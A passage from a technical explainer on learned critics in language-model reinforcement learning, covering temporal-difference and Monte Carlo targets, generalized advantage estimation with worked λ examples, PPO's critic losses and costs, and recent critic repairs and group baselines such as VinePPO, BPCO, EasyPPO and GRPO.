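Any gain for text must therefore come from the network. A critic computes all its predictions with the same parameters instead of storing a separate entry for each prefix, so training on one prefix also changes its predictions for similar ones. Suppose two solutions reach the same equation in different words. If the critic assigns similar values to both, temporal-difference learning can use the ending of one solution to update the value estimates for the early steps of the other, as in the example of the shop's checkout page.

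Monte Carlo regression also benefits from the network's ability to generalize. Most prefixes deep in a long text occur only once in the training data, so the average in Yu and colleagues' proof is usually a single 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.6 for such a prefix has to come from the outcomes of similar prefixes. Bootstrapping also uses these pooled predictions as training targets.

That can also do harm. If the critic fails to detect a sign error three lines back, it may give a solution that will fail much the same value as a sound one that ends in the same equation, and the earlier steps then get an inflated target. In the shop example, this is the case where the chance of a sale at checkout depends on which page the visitor saw. Cheikhi and Russo point out that for approximate value functions, the main convergence guarantee permits a larger final error for temporal-difference learning than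 for Monte Carlo regression, and researchers have known since the 1990s of cases where temporal-difference learning diverges. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a learned representation should balance accuracy against the benefits of forgetting the past.

### Mixing the two

Training a policy requires advantages, and the same choice arises there. The simplest estimate of an advantage is the temporal-difference residual, which is the target minus the prediction:

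$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

With a perfect critic, this is exactly the advantage of the token $y_t$. With an imperfect one, it helps to wait for some of the later text before relying on a prediction. Adding up $k$ residuals cancels the predictions in between:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\delta_{t+l} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

If $k$ reaches the end of the text, no later prediction is left and the estimate is the actual return minus $\hat V(s_t)$.

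Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average the estimates for all $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each additional step:

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{k-1}\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The second form follows because the residual $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots) = \lambda^l$. Residuals past the end of the text are zero. The original formula also has a discount factor, which is 1 here. A program can compute all the advantages in one backward sweep, because each advantage is the residual at its position plus $\lambda$ times the next advantage.

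In the three-token text, the residuals are 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The first advantage at $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0.2 − 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.25. The table gives the rest:

| Token | Prediction before it | Residual | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
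| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The choice of $\lambda$ even changes the sign for the second token. Training makes that token less likely at $\lambda = 0$, because the predicted value fell after it, but more likely at $\lambda = 1$, because the text turned out better than the critic expected.

Adding an advantage back to the critic's prediction gives a training target for the critic, called the $\lambda$-return. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the three targets are 0.75, 0.8 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the temporal-difference targets, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the Monte Carlo targets.

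Schulman and colleagues show that $\lambda = 1$ leaves the policy gradient unbiased however bad the critic is, while a lower $\lambda$ adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate. Suppose the critic correctly gives the prompt in the earlier example a value of 0.48 but gives the prefix after step A a value of 0.6 instead of 0.9. Treating the rest of the text as one further step, the estimated advantage of A has the following average and spread:

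| $\lambda$ | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The true advantage is 0.42. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is always 0.12, and more samples won't correct it. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is right on average, but any single text gives either 0.52 or −0.48. The bias comes from the predictions for later prefixes. An error in the prediction for the prompt would matter much less, because that prediction is only a baseline.

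Even when the gradient is unbiased, the credit assigned within a particular text can be wrong. Wang and colleagues note that at $\lambda = 1$, the advantages of two neighbouring tokens differ only by the change in the critic's prediction between them. When they compared these predicted changes with rollouts, the signs agreed only about half the time, as often as they would by guessing. Such a critic mostly fails to reduce the noise when $\lambda$ is 1, but its errors push training in the wrong direction when $\lambda$ is low.

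### What happens in long texts

The residual at the last token contains the actual score, and its weight in the advantage of a token $l$ positions earlier is $\lambda^l$. This weight becomes tiny in a long text:

| $\lambda$ | 100 tokens before the end | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | effectively 0 |
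| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic is the same as for a discount factor, but a discount changes what the critic should predict. A low $\lambda$ is harmless if the critic is accurate, because the immediate change in value already contains all the credit due to a token.

Setting $\lambda$ below 1 causes trouble when the critic predicts poorly, as it does early in training. Suppose it predicts 0.5 for every prefix of a 1,000-token text that scores 1. All the residuals are zero except the last, which is 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.99$ the first token gets an advantage of about 0.00002, so the text's success barely affects how the model starts its next answer. At $\lambda = 1$ the first token gets 0.5.

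The critic's own training has the same problem. If the critic stored a separate value for each prefix, each pass over the data would carry the score back by one token at $\lambda = 0$, and would carry most of it back by about 100 tokens at $\lambda = 0.99$. A network can do better by generalizing, but this isn't guaranteed.

Schulman and colleagues developed the method for simulated robots, which can receive a reward at every time step, so useful feedback usually comes soon after an action. Lambert gives $\lambda = 0.95$ as a common default for language models. That value suits short texts much better than long ones. The score of a 50-token summary has a weight of 0.08 at the first token, while the weight for a 23,000-token answer is effectively zero. Later methods use different values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy, or make $\lambda$ depend on text length.

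### The critic in early preference training

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers began training language models on human preferences for tasks such as summarizing text and following instructions. The standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017 and normally includes a critic. The score for each output came from a reward model trained on human comparisons between texts. Researchers also measured how far the policy had drifted from a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this training.

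One round of training went roughly as follows:

1. The policy wrote a batch of texts.
2. The reward model scored each text, the reference model computed the probability of each token, and the critic predicted a value for each prefix.
3. A backward sweep turned the scores and predictions into advantages and $\lambda$-returns.
4. Gradient steps updated the policy using the advantages and the critic using the $\lambda$-returns.

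The critic typically began as a copy of the language model or another saved version of it. It already represented text well, but its new output layer had not been trained to predict scores, so its first predictions carried little information. Lambert writes that research has not established best practices for training a value function from a language model.

The reward model stayed fixed during this process, but the critic had to keep learning because the values it predicted changed with the policy.

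PPO also usually subtracted a small penalty at every token for drifting from the reference model, so the critic had to predict the reward model's score minus the penalties still to come. If a prefix had an expected score of 0.5 and 200 tokens left, with an average penalty of 0.001 per token, the correct prediction was 0.3.

PPO had separate losses for the policy and the critic. The policy loss used the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the text. Training maximized the average of

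$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where the clip function limits the ratio to a narrow range, with $\varepsilon$ often set to 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage had become 20% more likely, the batch gave no further reason to raise its probability. This matters because PPO often takes several gradient steps on the same batch. The critic's predictions count as fixed numbers in this loss, so the policy update can't change the critic to make the advantages look better.

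The critic's loss was half the squared difference between its prediction and the target. Many implementations also clipped this loss. They computed it a second time with the prediction held within 0.2 of its value at the start of the round, and used the larger of the two results. Suppose the critic first predicted 0.3, the target is 1, and after a few steps the prediction has reached 0.6. The ordinary loss is 0.08, and the loss with the prediction held at 0.5 is 0.125. The second loss is larger, so it is used, but it has no gradient because 0.5 is a fixed limit, and the prediction stops moving. If the prediction had instead fallen to 0, the ordinary loss would be larger, and its gradient would move the prediction back up. Clipping therefore slows the critic's progress toward its target but still lets it correct a move in the wrong direction.

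PPO required keeping four large models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. The reward and reference models only had to run, so they needed one stored number per parameter. The policy and the critic were also being trained, so each of their parameters also needed a gradient and, with the usual optimizer, two running averages. If all four models are the same size, the total is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 stored numbers per parameter, four of them for the critic. This count leaves out the intermediate results that a model has to store for each text during training, which add to the critic's share.

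The critic's share of the computation is similar. Besta and colleagues count a training step as about three forward passes, so the critic needs about four per token, including the one for its predictions. The other three models together need about six, including generating the text. The critic's share of the elapsed time is probably smaller, because generating text is slow and the critic doesn't generate any. The critic's memory use was harder to avoid, and it is one reason several later methods drop the critic.

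## Testing a learned critic and repairing it

A critic can have a low training loss and still be inaccurate, because it is trained on noisy scores or, with bootstrapping, partly on its own predictions. Researchers therefore test critics against rollouts. A test needs only a sample of prefixes, so researchers can run far more rollouts per prefix than they could during training.

### Comparing a critic with rollouts

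The simplest test compares the critic's prediction for each prefix with the average score of many rollouts from that prefix. Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the average of 256 rollouts. That average is noisy, so when the true value is 0.5, even a perfect critic would be marked wrong about 11% of the time.

Training depends on comparing possible next steps, so a critic should also rank them correctly. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five next steps from the same starting point, estimated the value of each with rollouts, and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. Random guessing would pick the best step 20% of the time.

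A critic can also be tested on changes within a single text. Wang and colleagues took eight answers to each of 64 problems and ran 128 rollouts from each of nine points in every answer. They then checked whether the critic's predictions moved in the same direction as the rollout averages between neighbouring points. The agreement of about half mentioned earlier fell from 50.3% at the first checkpoint to 45.9% at the last. In one answer, the policy wrongly concluded that $x = 0$ was the only solution to an equation. The rollout average fell by 0.99 at that point, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

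*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes a related pattern called value flattening, in which the critic's predictions barely change along an answer, even where the rollout averages change sharply. The problem isn't specific to language, since it also occurred in FrozenLake, a toy game in which an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. There, the critic's predictions became smoother as the grid grew.

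### What explained variance can hide

Explained variance is cheaper to track because it can use the targets that training already produces:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\text{target} - \text{prediction})}{\text{Var}(\text{target})}$$

It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic that always predicts the same number, and it can be negative.

If the targets are observed scores, even a perfect critic has an explained variance below 1. In the earlier example, the prompt has a value of 0.48, and the correct predictions after the first step are 0.9 and 0.2. Those predictions explain only 47% of the variance in the final score, because the rest depends on tokens the model hasn't written yet.

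A critic can also have a high explained variance and still be unable to rank steps. Suppose half the prompts have a value of 0.7 and half have 0.3, and each possible next step raises or lowers the value by 0.1. A critic that has only learned how hard each prompt is will predict 0.7 or 0.3. This explains 80% of the variance in the values after the step, but all candidate steps for the same prompt get the same prediction.

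The measure becomes almost meaningless when the target contains the critic's own predictions. Suppose a critic predicts some constant $c$ at every token of a text, with a different $c$ for each text. All the temporal-difference residuals are zero except the last, so the $\lambda$-return $l$ positions before the end is

$$c + \lambda^l (R - c)$$

At $\lambda = 0.99$ and 1,000 tokens from the end, the second term is at most about 0.00004 for pass/fail scores and predictions between 0 and 1. The target is practically $c$, so explained variance is close to 1 even if $c$ is unrelated to the score. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) observed this in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, where explained variance against bootstrapped targets quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable. Measuring explained variance against the observed scores removes the problem.

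Even then, explained variance needs to be read alongside the policy's performance. In *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026), one critic's explained variance approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, perhaps because a collapsed policy's scores are easy to predict.

### Replacing the critic with rollouts

VinePPO, a method from Kazemnejad and colleagues, keeps PPO but replaces its critic with value estimates from nine rollouts at each step boundary. The policy update uses only the original answers, not the extra rollouts.

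Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). They first fine-tuned each model on the worked solutions in the dataset. During reinforcement learning, the model generated 64 answers to every training problem, and a program scored each answer 1 if its final result was correct and 0 otherwise. They tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO, so the two methods differed only in how they estimated values.

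VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO for both models on both datasets, with a larger lead on the competition problems. On those problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's PPO critic started with low accuracy and improved until 65% of its value estimates were within 0.05 of the 256-rollout average. For the nine-rollout estimates, that share stayed between 70% and 90%. Their advantage must come mostly from prefixes where the outcome is nearly certain, because at a true value of 0.5, the closest results nine rollouts can give are 4/9 and 5/9, both more than 0.05 away.

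The critic's errors grew toward the end of a solution, while the rollouts' errors shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic does worse on later steps because they are more varied, whereas the opening steps resemble its training data. Rollouts become more accurate because fewer outcomes remain possible near the end.

On the ranking test, the critic scored close to 20% for most of training, even though its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. Most likely it had learned which problems were hard without learning which steps helped. Bootstrapping can't explain the gap between the two measures, because the critic trained with $\lambda = 1$ and the researchers measured explained variance against rollout averages.

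Each VinePPO iteration took longer, but the method needed fewer iterations to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| Model | Seconds per iteration, PPO | Seconds per iteration, VinePPO | Reduction in iterations | Reduction in total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

The average iteration times imply a saving closer to 1.9 times for the smaller model, so the reported figure of 3.0 may depend on which part of training one counts. VinePPO also saves the memory a critic would use, which is 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model and its optimizer. Raising the number of rollouts $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 made the smaller model more accurate, and it also learned faster in elapsed time despite the extra sampling.

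These experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters, answers of at most 1,024 tokens, and a program that could check every answer. Rollouts take far more compute when answers are longer, as the earlier table shows. Estimates from nine rollouts were also visibly noisy. In one of the paper's examples, two routine, correct steps in adding a fraction got advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. The PPO runs show only that one way of training a critic works badly, so a better one might still close the gap.

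### Preparing the critic and choosing λ

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, saw PPO fail on long mathematical reasoning. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

They traced the shortening to how the critic was initialized. Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which is trained to score finished texts and tends to give incomplete ones lower scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise as a text gets longer, whether or not the text is improving. Early tokens come before more of this rise, so they get larger advantages than later ones. The checker in these experiments did not score short answers higher, but the biased advantages still pushed the policy toward them.

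Their method, VC-PPO, first freezes the policy and trains the critic on the observed scores of the policy's answers. The loss falls quickly at first, as the critic learns the general range of scores, and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic learns which tokens matter during the slower phase. Pretraining the critic for 100 steps worked better than pretraining it for 50 or 150.

VC-PPO also uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic trains with $\lambda = 1$, so the final score reaches every prefix in full. The policy can use a lower value to reduce noise. The table gives accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, for a 32-billion-parameter model with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens.

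| Critic | Critic $\lambda$ | Policy $\lambda$ | AIME accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| Pretrained | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| Pretrained | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| Pretrained | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| Pretrained | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, compares the baseline in this table with a run that had twice the context. With equal context, the improvement is still large, from 5.6 to 41.9.

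Yuan and colleagues also argue that using any critic adds no bias to the policy gradient. If the critic is inaccurate, this is true only when the policy's $\lambda$ is 1. In this experiment, the reduction in noise at $\lambda = 0.99$ was apparently worth the bias.

A fixed $\lambda$ still treats short and long answers very differently. VAPO, a later recipe that builds on VC-PPO, instead sets the policy's $\lambda$ according to the length $L$ of each answer. Qi and colleagues give the rule as

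$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The weight of the last residual in the first token's advantage is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. At $\alpha = 0.4$ this weight is 0.08. An answer of 500 tokens gets $\lambda = 0.995$, and one of 24,000 tokens gets about 0.9999. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99, the weight would be 0.007 for the shorter answer and effectively zero for the longer one.

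### A recipe built one change at a time

Most of these methods change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what helped. Qi and colleagues tested changes one by one on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already solve. A working recipe should solve nearly all of such a small, easy set. If it doesn't, the optimization is at fault, since the model has enough capacity and gets enough reward. They also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 to check for overfitting.

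PPO failed this test even with $\lambda = 1$. Its training score rose and then collapsed. Qi and colleagues first changed the limit on policy updates. PPO limits the relative change in a token's probability, so a 20% limit lets a probability of 0.5 rise to 0.6 but lets a probability of 0.001 rise only to 0.0012. A variant called DPPO instead limits the absolute change, with the same limit for every token, and this made training stable. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made it unstable again, because errors in the critic's predictions now entered the advantages. The team kept that setting as a stress test for changes to the critic.

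The next change was to bound the critic's predictions. An ordinary critic can predict 1.3 even when scores only range from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$, an answer that passes would then get an advantage of −0.3 at that token, and training would discourage a correct answer. Qi and colleagues pass the critic's raw output $z$ through an arctangent:

$$\hat V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}\right)$$

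This keeps every prediction between the lowest and highest possible scores, and it let the training score approach 1. Fitting the critic to observed scores, as in VC-PPO, then made training faster and steadier.

They also removed advantage normalization. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. As the policy gets close to its best possible performance, the true advantages shrink, and the updates should shrink with them. Normalization prevents this. For example, it turns advantages of 0.01 and 0.03 into −1 and +1, which magnifies small errors and treats a slightly good token as a bad one. Without normalization, the training score was about the same, but accuracy on AIME held up better.

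A critic is only needed during training, so it can use information that the policy won't have. Qi and colleagues trained a privileged critic, which received the reference answer to each problem along with the problem itself, while the policy received only the problem. The problem determines the answer, so the extra input doesn't change the true value of a prefix, but it makes that value easier to predict. If the reference answer is 42, for example, the critic can lower its estimate when a solution is heading toward 56. The baseline remains valid because the reference answer doesn't depend on which token the policy writes next. Systems trained to play the video game StarCraft II have also given the critic parts of the game state hidden from the player.

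On the small dataset, the privileged critic had higher explained variance and the policy learned faster, but accuracy on AIME peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. Qi and colleagues tested the last change, VAPO's length-based $\lambda$, without the privileged information. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.99, the policy fitted the training problems fastest but then lost accuracy on AIME. With $\lambda$ set to 1, it avoided the decline but learned more slowly. The length-based rule gave the best compromise.

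The combined recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), also worked at larger scale. Qi and colleagues compared it with a strong critic baseline that already had observed-score targets and a length-based $\lambda$. On about 40,000 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens, BPCO did better in training and testing. Showing the critic the reference answers helped further, this time without early overfitting. Removing the bound on predictions hurt performance, but restoring normalization made only a modest difference. BPCO also beat the critic baseline on two 30-billion-parameter models.

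On open-ended prompts, where a language model scored each answer against a written rubric, BPCO learned faster than the critic baseline. Letting the critic see the rubric raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy, so a more accurate critic doesn't always lead to better training. BPCO requires a known range of possible scores, and the privileged version, in which the critic sees information such as the rubric, also requires access to that information from the scorer.

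### Predicting a distribution of scores

Another repair changes the form of the critic's prediction. A categorical critic divides the range of possible scores into bins and gives each bin a probability, much as a language model gives each token a probability. The predicted value is the average of the bin centres $z_i$, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_i p_i(s)\, z_i$$

*Start Classifying* (2026) tests a version with 101 bins, called HL-Gauss. HL-Gauss spreads a target's weight over nearby bins in a bell curve instead of putting it all in one bin, so the loss is smaller for a near miss than for a distant one. The rest of PPO stays the same, and the policy update uses only the average of the predicted distribution.

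On five sets of competition problems, this raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 15.9% to 18.7%. With simpler critics, the model's accuracy was 17.6% when the critic divided each target's weight between the two nearest bins, 14.9% when it put all the weight in one bin, and 15.5% when it had only two bins. Having more outputs therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

The categorical critic was also more accurate on partial solutions to AIME problems, when compared with reference estimates from 256 rollouts per partial solution. Its Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 19% lower than the ordinary critic's. The difference was largest on partial solutions that were more likely to fail than to pass, where the ordinary critic often overestimated the chance of passing.

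The paper also points to the ordinary critic's lopsided advantages, which averaged −0.60 for failed answers and +0.23 for successful ones. With the categorical critic, the averages were about −0.46 and +0.46. An accurate critic's advantages average to zero over all answers, so the two averages should be equal in size only if half the answers succeed. If a third succeed, the average for successes should be twice the size of the average for failures. The comparison with rollouts is therefore better evidence that the critic improved.

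### Truncated answers and noisy scores

Zhou and colleagues found a problem in how training programs handle answers that hit the length limit. The score of an unfinished answer is often misleading, so some programs leave such answers out of the policy update. Leaving them out of the critic's training too makes the critic predict the average score of finished answers instead of the average score of all answers.

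Suppose a policy finishes half its answers, and finished answers score 0.8 on average while truncated ones score 0. The true value of the prompt is then 0.4. A critic trained on all the answers predicts 0.4, so finished answers get an average advantage of +0.4, which reinforces finishing. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.8, so their average advantage is zero and finishing is no longer reinforced. The policy could then shift to finishing only 10% of its answers, with an average score of 0.9 on those. The average score of finished answers would rise, but the overall average would fall from 0.4 to 0.09.

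Something similar happened when Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on open-ended programming problems. When they removed truncated answers from both the policy and critic updates, scores on the finished answers improved, but the share of truncated answers approached 100%. Their method, EasyPPO, removes truncated answers from the policy update but keeps them in the critic update.

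EasyPPO also makes two changes to the critic's training. For a given prefix, the average squared size of the critic's gradient is proportional to

$$(\hat V - V)^2 + \text{Var}(R)$$

As the predictions improve, the first term shrinks and the noise in the scores dominates. Prompts with highly variable scores then influence the critic most, even if its predictions for them are already correct. EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its scores. It also splits each batch into four smaller updates and limits the size of each, so one extreme answer affects fewer of the others.

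Zhou and colleagues compared several methods on programming problems (FrontierCS), math problems (AIME 2024), and questions that require a search engine (Search-R1). The table gives each run's best test score on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, truncated answers removed from policy update | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
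| PPO with categorical critic | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
| VAPO (without one auxiliary loss) | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

EasyPPO came first on all three tasks, but each number comes from a single run, and a 1.5-point difference on AIME's 30 problems is less than half a problem. The evidence for its stability is stronger. In three more runs of each method on the programming problems, EasyPPO never collapsed, while PPO with only the policy-side filter collapsed twice.

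The other rows suggest that some repairs don't transfer well. The categorical critic helped on the search questions but not on the other two tasks. VAPO did worse than PPO on two of the three tasks. In their own comparison on mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that VAPO scored 2.6 points below PPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and about level with it for an 8-billion-parameter one.

EasyPPO needs several answers to each prompt to measure how much the scores vary, and these experiments used 16 or 32. BPCO needs only one, which helps when answers are long or prompts are plentiful.

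### Adding up the evidence token by token

Wang and colleagues designed their critic, TPPO, to follow changes in value within a text. It uses Bayes' rule. With pass/fail scores a value is a probability of passing, and each new token is a piece of evidence about the outcome. The evidence adds up if one expresses probabilities as log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log\frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{pass})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{fail})}$$

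In the running example, 75% of passing texts go through step A, compared with about 7.7% of failing texts, so step A is 9.75 times as common among passing texts. The odds of passing from the prompt alone are 0.48 to 0.52, or about 0.923. Multiplying by 9.75 gives odds of 9 to 1 after step A, a probability of 0.9.

An ordinary critic predicts each value separately. TPPO's critic instead outputs one number per token and converts the running total to a probability. It trains on the same final scores as PPO and needs no extra rollouts. Across seven sets of math problems, average accuracy rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

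These are among the largest gains over PPO from recent repairs, but it's not clear that better tracking of individual steps explains them. With the policy held fixed, TPPO predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss function. On the changes that rollouts could measure most reliably, it reached 53.9%, which is only slightly better than chance.

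Some of the benefit may come from keeping predictions between 0 and 1, as in BPCO. An ordinary critic with bounded outputs and TPPO's loss function improved on PPO, although TPPO did better. The loss function also matters. When Wang and colleagues kept the running sum but went back to squared error, performance deteriorated early in training.

### Letting the critic reason first

All the critics so far make each prediction in a single pass, without first working through the problem. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this limits what these critics can learn. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some value functions require more sequential computation than a network of fixed depth can perform in one pass. The values of ordinary mathematics solutions may not be among them, so Shan and colleagues also tested the idea by training single-pass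 critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, with ten runs at each size. The larger critics were no more accurate, and results varied widely between runs.

The proposed alternative is a generative critic, a language model that writes out its reasoning about a partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy model's size and recent success rate. The critic first learns from examples of such reasoning written by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then trains it to make its predictions match the observed scores.

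The second stage matters because a value depends on the policy that will finish the solution. Even with the information about the policy, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, while the trained 8-billion-parameter critic had an error of 0.051.

Generative critics were more accurate than ordinary ones at every size, and their accuracy improved as they got larger. They also ranked possible next steps better:

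| Number of candidates | Guessing (%) | Ordinary critic (%) | Generative critic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

The ordinary critic did better here than in Kazemnejad and colleagues' test, possibly because it had been pretrained on a fixed policy. But even the generative critic failed to identify the best of eight steps two-thirds of the time. Its whole-number scores are also too coarse to show the small changes in value that most steps make.

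The policy improved less than the critic did. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, and most of the difference came from two of the six. Each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as in ordinary PPO.

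## Choosing between sampled and learned baselines

Methods without a critic dominate current practice, according to a survey by Yang and colleagues, and most current training doesn't use rollouts from the middle of a text either. Usually, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and the baseline is their average score. That average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value, $V(x)$, with the same standard error as any other average of rollouts.

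All the answers start from the prompt, so their scores contain no information about later prefixes. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the $\lambda = 1$ advantage with one baseline for the whole answer, so every token gets the same credit. In the running example, a text that goes through step A and then fails gets −0.48 at every token, including A, whose true advantage is +0.42. Training can still learn that A is good, but it needs many texts to do so. The 90% of texts through A that pass get +0.52, which brings the average for A to +0.42.

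### The RLOO and GRPO formulas

Suppose the $K$ answers to a prompt score $R_1, \dots, R_K$. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group, $\bar R$, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, $\sigma_R$:

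$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. For four answers that score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the group average and the standard deviation are both 0.5:

| Answer | Score | Average of the others | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −1 |
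| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +0.5 | +1 |

Leaving out an answer's own score makes the baseline independent of that answer's tokens, which keeps the gradient unbiased. The group average breaks this rule, but the damage is slight. An answer's own score makes up $1/K$ of the average, so

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}$$

The Dr. GRPO advantages are therefore three quarters of the RLOO ones here. This shortens the expected gradient without changing its direction.

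Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much each prompt counts. Four answers with scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 would also get advantages of ±1, although the differences may be noise. With pass/fail scores and groups of up to 16, a group with both passes and fails has a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.5, so the distortion is limited. Graded scores have no such minimum. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) found that group standard deviations in a simulated control task differed by a factor of more than 600, and that GRPO did worse on this task with the division than without it.

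### Why critics fell out of use

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) made an early case against PPO for preference training. It argued that a pretrained model already concentrates probability on a few sensible tokens, so gradients are less noisy than in robotics and there is little reason to accept bias in exchange for lower variance. In its experiments, PPO's reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ went from 1 to 0. A plain policy gradient beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, and RLOO also beat PPO. However, the plain policy gradient still used a learned baseline, so that comparison is stronger evidence against bootstrapping than against critics.

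The larger shift came after DeepSeek-R1, which reached strong reasoning performance with GRPO in 2025. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers then largely abandoned critics because of memory use, complexity and unreliable value estimates. A group average needs no second model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the average also adjusts automatically for prompt difficulty, which a critic has to learn.

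The evidence against critics was weaker than their disappearance suggests. According to *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), DeepSeek's R1 report compared only $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 1$ for long answers. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final score has almost no weight in the advantages of early tokens in a long answer.

### What a group costs

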